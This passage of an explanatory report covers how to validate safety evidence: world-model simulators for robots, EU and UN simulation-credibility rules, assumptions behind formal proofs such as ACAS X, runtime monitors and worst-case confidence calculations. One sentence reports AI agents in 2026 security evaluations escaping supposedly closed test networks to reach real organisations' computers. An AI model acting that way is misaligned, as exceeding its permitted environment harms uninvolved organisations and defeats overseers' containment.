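Other world models err in the opposite direction, so developers can't apply a standard correction to a new one. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality. The comparison with reality measured how far the policies progressed through each task. It had only five real attempts for each task and policy, so a single lucky attempt could raise the average progress by as much as 20 percentage points.

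The scoring of the videos can also be wrong. People scored them in the Google DeepMind study, but many teams use another AI model. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its automated judge gave higher scores than people did, and sometimes gave full marks to videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

### The right score with the wrong failures

A policy can fail equally often in two simulators but for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for this mismatch. The reference data came from 6,500 runs in two conventional simulators and 400 runs on a real humanoid robot, which swept up rubbish and collected clothes.

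The researchers sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. On one simulated platform, the world models' average error in predicting how often these failures occurred ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. If a robot drops a cloth but the world model shows it reaching for the basket, the robot's developers may spend months improving the wrong part of the policy. All seven models, including the one that best predicted success rates, were also poor at predicting which policies would fail at which stage of a task.

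The team then looked for small changes that made a policy fail, such as moving the basket a little. On that platform, the world models understated the change in the success rate in 95.2 per cent of their responses. The team ran this test only against conventional simulators. It also chose pairs of conditions in which the success rate fell from one to the other, so the test could not show how often world models predict a drop that doesn't happen. But understating a drop is the more dangerous error, because it makes the policy look safe in conditions where it fails.

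Rare failures are even harder to validate. Suppose a robot hits someone's hand once in 10,000 attempts. A simulator that never shows this would overstate the success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to visibly affect the correlation. The accident would probably not occur in 1,600 real attempts either, and the tester could then say with 95 per cent confidence only that its rate was below about one in 530.

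A world model is also likely to be least accurate about rare accidents, because its training data contain so few of them. Correlations in the data may cause other errors. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes predicting what usually accompanies poor visibility from predicting what would happen if visibility got worse. If drivers in the recordings slowed down in fog, for instance, a world model might learn that fog is fairly safe and underestimate the danger to a vehicle that doesn't slow down.

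Simulators can still help people find rare failures. The Google DeepMind team generated scenes containing hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. The team then reproduced both failures on a real robot, using props. Testers can check a simulated accident this way, but if no accident occurs in the simulator, they cannot tell whether the policy is safe or the simulator cannot reproduce the failure.

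### What vehicle rules require

Vehicle manufacturers cannot safely stage every dangerous situation on a road, so regulators accept some evidence from simulation if the manufacturer shows the simulator is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, travel on a fixed route or park themselves. It covers the *toolchain*, meaning all the simulation programs and models the manufacturer uses to validate the driving system.

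The manufacturer has to give the approval authority a "simulation handbook" with evidence on these subjects, among others:

| Subject | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the toolchain is for, its assumptions and its limits |
| Code verification | Tests for numerical and logical flaws, including convergence and exact solutions where applicable |
| Calculation verification | Estimates of numerical error, small enough not to affect validation |
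| Sensitivity | Which parameters affect the results most |
| Validation | Agreement with real data, by measures and thresholds set beforehand |
| Uncertainty | The effect of uncertain inputs, parameters and model structure, with safety margins where needed |

The amount of scrutiny depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. ASME's standard for medical devices uses much the same two factors. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. The result is an envelope, the range of uses for which the manufacturer may rely on the toolchain.

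The regulation sets no general limit on the difference between simulation and reality. The manufacturer proposes a tolerance and has to justify it for each test objective. This is reasonable, since a camera model and a braking model need different tolerances, but it depends heavily on the authority's ability to question the manufacturer's choice.

One requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. This is too strict, because no finite set of tests can guarantee it, just as stops from 10 m/s could not show how a shuttle's brakes would behave at 20 m/s. Authorities will find it easier to enforce the envelope than this requirement.

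Most of the framework suits a physics simulator better than a learned one. A manufacturer can validate a physics simulator's models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, then together. If a single network generates the whole scene, it may have no separate parts to test. Convergence tests and comparisons with exact solutions would mostly not apply either, so the manufacturer would need much stronger validation to make up for the missing verification. The regulation still requires the manufacturer to measure how much the results of a random model vary and to be able to reproduce any run exactly. Both requirements are useful for video models, which can generate different futures from the same starting image.

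The regulation is in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, adding requirements for self-parking vehicles but leaving the rules on credibility unchanged. The new requirements are a first step towards lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle.

The UN's rules are at an earlier stage. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object to the regulation, UN Regulation No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

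The new rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles on the road and, as UN News (2026) reports, show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the companion Global Technical Regulation relied on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. As in the EU, much then depends on how authorities judge the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026) records a first meeting on 15 October to discuss how to apply the rules in practice. GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved questions in separate talks on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations.

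### The Stanford brief on learned environments

Rules for AI have mostly covered what a system generates and, more recently, what it is allowed to do. The Stanford brief argues that world models add a third thing to oversee, the validity of the learned environment. An error in that environment can look entirely realistic and go unnoticed, while affecting every system trained there, every certificate based on tests there, and any safety proof that uses the world model.

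Engineers have defined validation by intended use for decades, so the principle is older than the brief suggests. The scale of reuse is a better reason for concern. A faulty braking model affects one type of vehicle, but a fault in a popular world model could affect many companies that train and test their machines in it.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues find that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Some benchmarks measure only how good a video looks, and even those that test physical understanding can give high scores to models with serious weaknesses. *WorldFailBench*, which appeared three months later, fills part of this gap, but its real-world data cover just two household tasks. Zhang, Wald and colleagues' brief recommends public funding for better measurement, independent evaluators who also choose the test conditions,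 and continued field testing until the new methods mature.

Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the brief's authors, runs World Labs, which sells world models. The institute says its funders have no control over its research. The brief's finding on benchmarks is unflattering to the industry, but developers will welcome its view that rigid regulation would be premature.

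### Validating a class of model or a use

A regulator could base validation requirements on the class of model. The brief describes three classes: *renderers*, which generate images of a world; *simulators*, which calculate how it behaves; and *planners*, which choose actions. Each class could have its own tests, which a developer would pass once before selling the model. This would cost customers little, and the developer knows the model best.

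The same model can serve very different purposes. The Google DeepMind results are good evidence for using that world model to decide which of eight policies to try first on a real robot, but they would be poor evidence for letting the top-ranked policy work beside people. The model and its class would be the same in both cases. The brief adds that the classes are already merging, so developers could easily game or outgrow thresholds based on them.

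Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* sets out a framework for overseeing AI that ties safeguards to where and how people use a model. Validation is necessary when a model's output moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certificate that others rely on. Whoever deploys the system must establish what the environment has to represent for that use, and where it stops being reliable.

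Validating a simulator for each use is better for safety, but it takes more work because each new use needs its own evidence. The EU regulation reduces this work by letting manufacturers carry over results from earlier assessments. For example, tests of a camera model might serve for several vehicles, but each vehicle still needs its own braking tests.

Testing a simulator also requires access to it. The brief gives the example of a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle when the most useful simulator belongs to the vendor. If the vendor chooses all the scenarios, the agency cannot tell whether the shuttle is robust or does well only in those scenarios. The brief recommends that agencies examine the simulator themselves and combine its results with real-world tests.

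## Checking the assumptions of a safety proof

A simulator test covers only the situations somebody runs. Formal verification can cover every situation that fits a description, even if there are infinitely many, which makes it attractive for machines that can kill people. But somebody has to check separately that the real environment fits the description.

### From assumptions to a guarantee

A safety proof establishes a statement of this form:

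if the environment satisfies A, then the system satisfies G

A stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantee. For the driverless shuttle, A might be that the brakes slow it at 5 m/s² or more from the moment of the command, that its sensor reports the true distance to an obstacle, and that the obstacle stays still. G might be that the shuttle stops before reaching the obstacle.

A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, can confirm that G follows from A. It uses only logic and algebra, so it would accept the proof no matter how badly the real brakes worked. On the test track, the shuttle took between 10.1 and 10.9 m to stop from 10 m/s, whereas brakes that satisfied A would have stopped it within 10 m. A is therefore false for this shuttle. The theorem is still true, but it gives the operator no reason to believe G. The shuttle may still stop in time if the controller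 leaves room to spare, but the operator needs a different argument to show that.

A weaker assumption about the environment gives a stronger theorem. If the designers assume a braking deceleration of only 4.5 m/s², the proof covers weaker brakes, but the controller has to start braking 11.1 m from the obstacle instead of 10 m.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one part of a model requires a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² and another limits it to 4.8 m/s², no shuttle satisfies both, and a prover can derive any guarantee from the contradiction. A reviewer can rule this out by finding one recorded stop that satisfies every assumption.

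### How a reviewer can test the assumptions

The reviewer starts by listing every assumption, because the formal statement of the theorem contains only some of them. Others are in the equations of motion, the sensor model and the software that connects the controller to the hardware. The specification contains assumptions too. If it defines an obstacle as something the sensor has detected, an autonomous shuttle can hit an undetected pedestrian without violating the specification.

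The next step is to turn each assumption into something measurable. For example, "the brakes work properly" is too vague to test, so a crew could test whether the shuttle decelerates at 5 m/s² or more within 0.05 s of the command, on a dry road with a full load. Most proofs need such a limit to hold every time. An average of 5 m/s² is not enough, because about half the stops may fall short of it.

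Before testing, the reviewer should decide what happens if an assumption fails. The designers might prove the theorem again with a weaker assumption, or the operator might restrict where the shuttle runs. Some assumptions, such as clear visibility, hold only for a time, so the shuttle has to keep checking them. Zou adds that a planner, a simulator and a safety monitor may each use a different idea of the system's operating limits. The reviewer should check that the limits in the proof match those in the other components.

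The list of assumptions should include those that seem too obvious to test. In 2026, AI developers ran security evaluations on test networks they assumed were closed, but the AI agents reached real organisations' computers from those networks.

### What the ACAS X proof covers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, gives the pilot an *advisory*, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses among 16 advisories using a very large table of scores, which the designers calculated to make collisions unlikely while avoiding unnecessary alerts.

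For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers to find out when the system's advisories are safe. They wanted to rule out *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Their model assumes that ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft changes only its vertical speed. It also assumes that, for most advisories, the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and then accelerates at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Until then, the pilot may accelerate at as much as g/3 in either vertical direction.

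The theorem has this form, adapted from *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026):

(initial conditions and intruder in the safe region) → [(keep the advisory or issue a new safe one; pilot accelerates; aircraft move)*] no near mid-air collision

The star means that the steps in parentheses can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the result holds after every possible run. The part before the arrow contains only some of A, and the steps inside the brackets contain the rest, including the straight flight and the pilot's response.

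To find the safe region for a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues calculated the lowest path that a complying pilot could fly. If the pilot reacts at once, the height gained after t seconds is at least:

½at² + vt, until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate V

Vt − (V − v)²/2a, after that

Here v is the vertical speed at the start and a is the pilot's acceleration. An intruder is in the safe region if it always stays more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below this path. A pilot who climbs faster only increases the separation.

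Much depends on the pilot. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height and will be within 500 ft of each other in 12 seconds. One pilot gets an ACAS X advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second.

| Pilot's response | Height above the intruder after 12 seconds |
|---|---|
| Starts after 5 seconds, accelerates at g/4 | 136 ft |
| Starts after 8 seconds, accelerates at g/4 | 61 ft |
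| Starts after 5 seconds, accelerates at g/8 | 97 ft |

Only the first pilot avoids a near mid-air collision. The other two violate an assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Comparing the table with the safe regions

The theorem covers any system that issues only safe advisories, but the designers had not built the ACAS X table to meet that condition, so the table had to be checked against it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first checked a July 2014 version on 4,461,600 head-on encounters. In 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent, the advisory was outside the safe region. A different advisory would have been safe in 32,782 of these cases. In the other 11,524, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help.

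They then checked every point in the table of the next version, run 13, except those involving one newly added advisory. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the results were:

| Result | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or no safe advisory exists | 633 billion | 97.7% |
| Counterexample: a different advisory would have been safe | 15 billion | 2.3% |

The table is not 97.7 per cent safe, because that figure includes situations in which no advisory could guarantee separation. Some points also represent likelier encounters than others, so the 2.3 per cent is not the chance of bad advice in flight.

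*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a counterexample. The intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft higher, descending at 1,500 ft per minute, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at 1,980 ft per minute. They will pass each other in 20 seconds. If the pilot kept climbing at that rate, they would pass about 560 ft apart vertically. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot's aircraft levels off after gaining about 68 ft, the intruder descends to 100 ft above the pilot's starting height, and they pass about 32 ft apart. The ACAS X team had found the same fault independently by simulation and was correcting it in a later version.

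The first proof required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can change its advice as an encounter develops, so many counterexamples were less serious. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem that allows one later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. In a further 11 to 14 billion situations, no available advisory met the conditions of the proof. Those conditions are slightly stricter than necessary, so some of these situations may be safe.

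Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table but not a verification. The comparison did not cover two steps that ACAS X can take in flight. ACAS X interpolates between the table's points, which can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. ACAS X may then adjust the scores to allow for the ground or for another aircraft with ACAS X.

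### The assumptions that remain

A reviewer of the ACAS X proof would still have to test several assumptions in A, for instance like this:

| Assumption | What to measure | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot complies within 5 seconds at g/4 or more | Responses to real advisories, from flight recorders | Recalculate the safe regions with a slower or weaker response |
| The intruder flies straight at constant speed | Turns and changes in climb rate, from radar records of close encounters | Use a proof that allows manoeuvres |
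| ACAS X knows positions and speeds exactly | Errors in its estimates, using a more accurate tracking system | Add a margin to the required separation |
| The pilot receives the advisory in the table | Final advisories after interpolation and adjustment | Check each one against the safe region in flight |

Engineers can change the values for delay and acceleration without repeating the proof, because both are variables in the formulas for the safe regions. But no value covers a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one crew to climb and the crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

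Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the second assumption. They treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder chooses its own movements, even harmful ones, and proved that under certain conditions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near mid-air collision. They still had to assume a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because nobody can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. The reviewer must therefore find out how hard the intruder can climb or dive, which is easier than predicting whether it will turn.

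### Sixteen bugs in verified software

Software assumptions can fail as well as physical ones. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and each came with a machine-checked proof that the servers follow their *protocol*, the rules for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and tested it with simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

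| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar applied an old update again if the network duplicated a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions, IronFleet's tool could approve incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out a repeated request only once |
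| Protocols | 0 | – |

Most of the shim-layer bugs were ordinary mistakes about how computers behave. Verdi's programmers assumed a client's request would arrive in one piece, so a partial request crashed the server. Verdi also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

The specification bug in IronFleet was a missing requirement that servers ignore repeated requests. The running servers did ignore them, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched off that feature by changing seven lines of code, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. A user who expected the proof to guarantee it would have been wrong.

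The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for formal verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched for such bugs for more than eight months, and they found many in well-established systems without proofs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, objects that this comparison is unfair. He thinks the verified systems should be compared with systems that developers checked by other methods at the same cost. That comparison would better test whether proofs are worth the money, but it would not change where the 16 bugs were.

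One of Verdi's crashes occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The function ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the correctness of the function's result, but not the amount of memory needed to compute it.

The faulty connecting parts usually had only a few hundred lines of code, so a reviewer can test them intensively. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

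### Widening the model to fit the recordings

*Conformance testing* checks whether a model could have produced the behaviour that engineers have recorded. A model used in a proof usually allows a range of behaviour, such as any deceleration above some minimum. Let R(t) be the set of states that the model allows at time t, and y(t) the recorded state. The recording conforms if:

y(t) is in R(t) at every recorded time t

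If a recording does not conform to the model, the engineer widens the model until it does, and then proves the safety theorem again for the wider model.

A model with a minimum deceleration of 5 m/s² allows stops of up to 10 m, but all ten of the shuttle's stops were longer. The longest, 10.9 m, corresponds to an average deceleration of about 4.59 m/s². If the engineer lowers the minimum deceleration to 4.58 m/s², the model allows stops of up to 10.92 m, which covers all ten. The controller must then start braking at least 10.92 m from an obstacle, and the route's 11.5 m of clear road is still enough.

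Recording the speed throughout each stop is a stricter test. If the brakes engage 0.05 s late, the record shows no deceleration at first, which contradicts a model that assumes a deceleration of at least 4.58 m/s² from the moment of the command. The engineer therefore has to add a delay to the model instead of assuming weaker brakes, because the two give different stopping distances at other speeds.

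The model needs a separate allowance for measurement error. Otherwise the engineer may widen the range of brake behavior in the model to explain a fault in the speed sensor.

Conformance testing cannot cover behaviour that nobody has recorded. Even if conditions stay the same, an eleventh stop has a one in eleven chance of being longer than the first ten, so engineers usually widen the model a little further than the data require. Data from a dry road cannot show how far to widen it for ice.

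A model can also be widened too far. Suppose the shuttle crossed spilled oil during one recorded stop and took 14 m to stop. A model that included this stop would rule out running at 10 m/s with 11.5 m of clear road. The engineer could reasonably exclude oil from the intended use, but then "no oil on the road" becomes an assumption that somebody has to check while the shuttle is running.

### Monitors derived from the proof

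*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives checks on a safety proof's assumptions from the verified model. A theorem prover works out a condition that successive measurements must meet to be consistent with the model, and proves that the condition is correct. A computer on the machine then tests the condition during operation. While the condition holds, the safety proof applies to the machine's behavior. If it fails, the computer switches to a fallback action, such as braking.

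Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the level x and sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The tank can hold m litres, so the proof requires:

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 98 litres, and the controller acts every 5 seconds. To avoid overflow before the next action, the inflow must be at most 0.4 litres per second. A *controller monitor*, a term from Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, checks that the controller stays within this limit. Because the monitor rejects any unsafe choice, the controller can be an unverified program, even a neural network.

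A *model monitor* checks whether the physical system behaves as the model predicts. If the controller chooses 0.2 litres per second, the level should reach 99 litres after 5 seconds. If the sensor reads 99.3 litres, the extra water is inconsistent with the model, and the monitor starts to drain the tank.

This response works only if the departure from the model is small enough. The extra 0.3 litres means water is leaking in at 0.06 litres per second. If the controller had chosen the full 0.4 litres per second, the tank would have overflowed before the next check. To prevent this, the engineer must assume a maximum leak. For a leak of up to 0.1 litres per second, the controller must leave half a litre of room, which lowers the permitted inflow to 0.3 litres per second. The drain must also remove water faster than the leak adds it. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safety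 without a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. A monitor can then only detect a departure at the next measurement and start the fallback as early as possible.

The monitor is also software, so it has the same risks that Fonseca and colleagues found in other connecting code. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes work to reduce those risks by producing executable controllers from verified models and checking the proofs with a verified program.

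Jeannin and colleagues suggested using ModelPlex to check each final ACAS X advisory against the safe regions and replace any unsafe one. This would cover the interpolation and adjustments that the table comparison left out. But the check would use the same estimates of position and speed as ACAS X, so an error in them could make an unsafe advisory look safe. Once the aircraft were too close, the check would also have no safe advisory to substitute.

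A monitor cannot check what the environment will do next. An intruder aircraft that has flown straight for 20 seconds satisfies the model at every measurement, but it can still turn in the next second, when the pilot may no longer have time to avoid it.

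## Calculating how much confidence a proof passes on

Tests and monitors make it less likely that one of a proof's assumptions will fail unnoticed, but some chance always remains. The shuttle's operator can estimate that chance and use it to calculate how much confidence the proof justifies.

### Two ways for the shuttle to crash

Let F be a collision during one stop, and let A mean that every assumption in the proof holds during that stop. A collision happens either with A true or with A false, so its probability is:

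P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A flawless proof makes P(F | A) zero, which removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose an assumption fails in one stop in a hundred, and one such failure in ten causes a collision. The chance of a collision is then 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand per stop. Better brakes or a longer stretch of clear road can lower that figure, but checking the proof again cannot.

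### When the claimed risk is tiny

The identity also applies to a calculated risk if A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same doubts would barely change a claimed risk of 10 per cent.

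The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

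To estimate P(A), they split it into the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations)

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a model failure. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

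Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a form of matter that converts everything it touches. For a collider at Brookhaven in New York, physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, far higher than the risk they had estimated.

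The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be alive to notice. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion held despite the flaw.

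Some claims are far more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference on global catastrophes, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small on its own.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up. A flaw could also mean the risk is lower than claimed, but the estimate has almost no room to fall. They also accept that several independent arguments can shrink the second term. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three in sequence, each covering the case in which the one before it failed. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But arguments that share a physical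 theory are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

The weak point is P(F | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. The one in a thousand in their example is only an illustration. They show that a reader should not treat one in a billion as the probability of catastrophe, but the identity alone is not enough to calculate a better figure. For a shuttle, at least, engineers can measure how often a failed assumption leads to a collision.

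### The worst case behind a confidence level

An engineer usually doesn't know the exact failure rate, and may only be able to state how confident they are that it lies below some value. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what such a statement implies.

Suppose the engineer is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, so x is the remaining doubt. The statement leaves open where the rate lies within either part, so the worst case puts it as high as possible in both. With probability 1 − x the rate is exactly y, and with probability x the system fails every time. The chance that the next use fails is therefore at most:

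(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Doubt and failure rate count equally in this formula. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses can only claim a chance of failure of about 1 per cent, because the 1 per cent of doubt is far larger than the failure rate. To claim a chance of one in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

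Bishop and colleagues had seen assessors reason more loosely during the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain in the early 1990s. The software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted this less strict limit, and later tests supported it. But nobody had established how confident the regulators needed to be, or what to do about the doubt that remained.

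### The shuttle with a flawless proof

Suppose the designers widen the shuttle's environment model to allow stops of up to 11.4 m from 10 m/s, and correctly prove that the shuttle will never hit an obstacle if the assumptions hold. The crew then makes 300 stops, and no assumption fails.

If assumptions failed in a fraction p of stops, the chance of n clean stops in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that assumptions fail in less than 1 per cent of stops, but only if the 300 stops represent the shuttle's normal service and the crew would have noticed every violation. Reactor analysts use the same arithmetic to choose their 59 runs.

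Treating 95 per cent confidence as 5 per cent doubt also requires a starting opinion. It works if the engineer began by considering every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. With x = 0.05 and y = 0.01, and every violation counted as a collision, the worst case is:

0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0595

A flawless proof and 300 clean stops therefore guarantee only that the chance of a collision is below about 6 per cent per stop.

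Now the operator adds a monitor that catches nine violations in ten in time to prevent a collision. The rate of uncaught violations, y, falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, but the worst case falls only from 5.95 to 5.1 per cent. The monitor doesn't reduce x, because the engineer measured its success on known kinds of violation. In the 5 per cent of cases where the engineer is wrong about the shuttle, the cause may be something the monitor's sensors cannot detect. If the operator could show that the monitor also works in nine in ten of those cases, the worst case would fall to 0.6 per cent.

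### What better evidence would change

The engineer can gain confidence without making another stop by accepting a weaker claim about the failure rate. The 95 per cent level was only a convention, and the same 300 stops also show with 99 per cent confidence that assumptions fail in less than 1.5 per cent of stops.

| Evidence | Doubt x | Rate y | Worst case per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clean stops, 95% confidence | 5% | 1% | 5.95% |
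| The same, with the monitor | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 300 clean stops, 99% confidence | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 clean stops, 99.9% confidence | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.33% |

The crew would need more than 10,000 clean stops to bring the worst case below one in a thousand, the limit the operator set earlier for overruns. At a hundred stops a day, that would take over three months.

However, the worst case is too pessimistic, because it allows a 5 per cent chance that the shuttle breaks an assumption at every stop, even after the crew has watched 300 stops without a violation. An engineer who treated all violation rates as equally likely before the test, and then used its full result, would estimate a 1 in 302 chance (0.33 per cent) of a violation at the next stop.

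Bishop and colleagues offer a middle course for an engineer who can defend only one statement of confidence but then sees n further uses without a failure. The worst case still has two possible rates, y and some higher rate z, but the clean record makes the higher one less believable. The chance of failure at the next use is at most:

[(1 − x) × y(1 − y)ⁿ + x × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

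The engineer uses whichever z gives the largest result. With 95 per cent confidence in a rate below 1 per cent, the shuttle's worst case is 5.95 per cent. Ten more clean stops lower it to about 1.2 per cent, and a hundred lower it to 1.02 per cent. The worst case falls because, as Strigini (2023) explains in workshop slides, even a system from the unlucky group cannot be very bad after enough safe operation.

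This bound never falls below y, however many clean stops follow, because the engineer has claimed nothing about lower rates. It can fall below y if the engineer also gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.05 per cent. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the bound is 0.052 per cent, but it is 0.019 per cent if the expert also thought at the start that the system had an even chance of being perfect. Formal verification is a good reason to believe that a simple program may have no faults, but nobody could reasonably believe this about brakes, because they wear out.

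The 6 per cent also shouldn't be compounded over many stops, because the doubt concerns one shuttle, which is either sound or unsound at all of them. The worst case for a hundred stops is 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or a 35 per cent chance of no collision. An operator could easily treat the 6 per cent as a fixed chance at each stop and calculate only a 0.2 per cent chance. Bishop and colleagues warn that each such question needs its own worst-case calculation.

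Doubt can also be larger than the test suggests, for example if the crew made all its stops on one dry afternoon. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly safety assessments can fail. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are very improbable are often wrong. He recommends studying past claims to learn how much to doubt new ones.

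### Errors that add up over many steps

So far we have treated the environment model as either right or wrong during a stop. A probabilistic model can instead be slightly wrong at every step. Engineers can measure this error by the *total variation* between the model's probability distribution and the real one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to the same event. If the model gives an event a 3 per cent chance and the real chance is 5 per cent, the total variation is at least 0.02.

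Suppose the total variation between the model and reality is at most ε for one step, whatever state the system is in. Mathematicians can then pair each random step in the model with a random step in reality so that the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε. If both start in the same state, the chance that they have separated after H steps is at most:

1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

As long as the real run and the model's run have not separated, either both are safe or both have failed. The real chance of failure is therefore at most the model's chance plus Hε. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and H = 1,000 steps, Hε is 0.1. A proof that the system fails at most once in a million runs of the model would then guarantee only that it fails in at most about 10 per cent of real runs.

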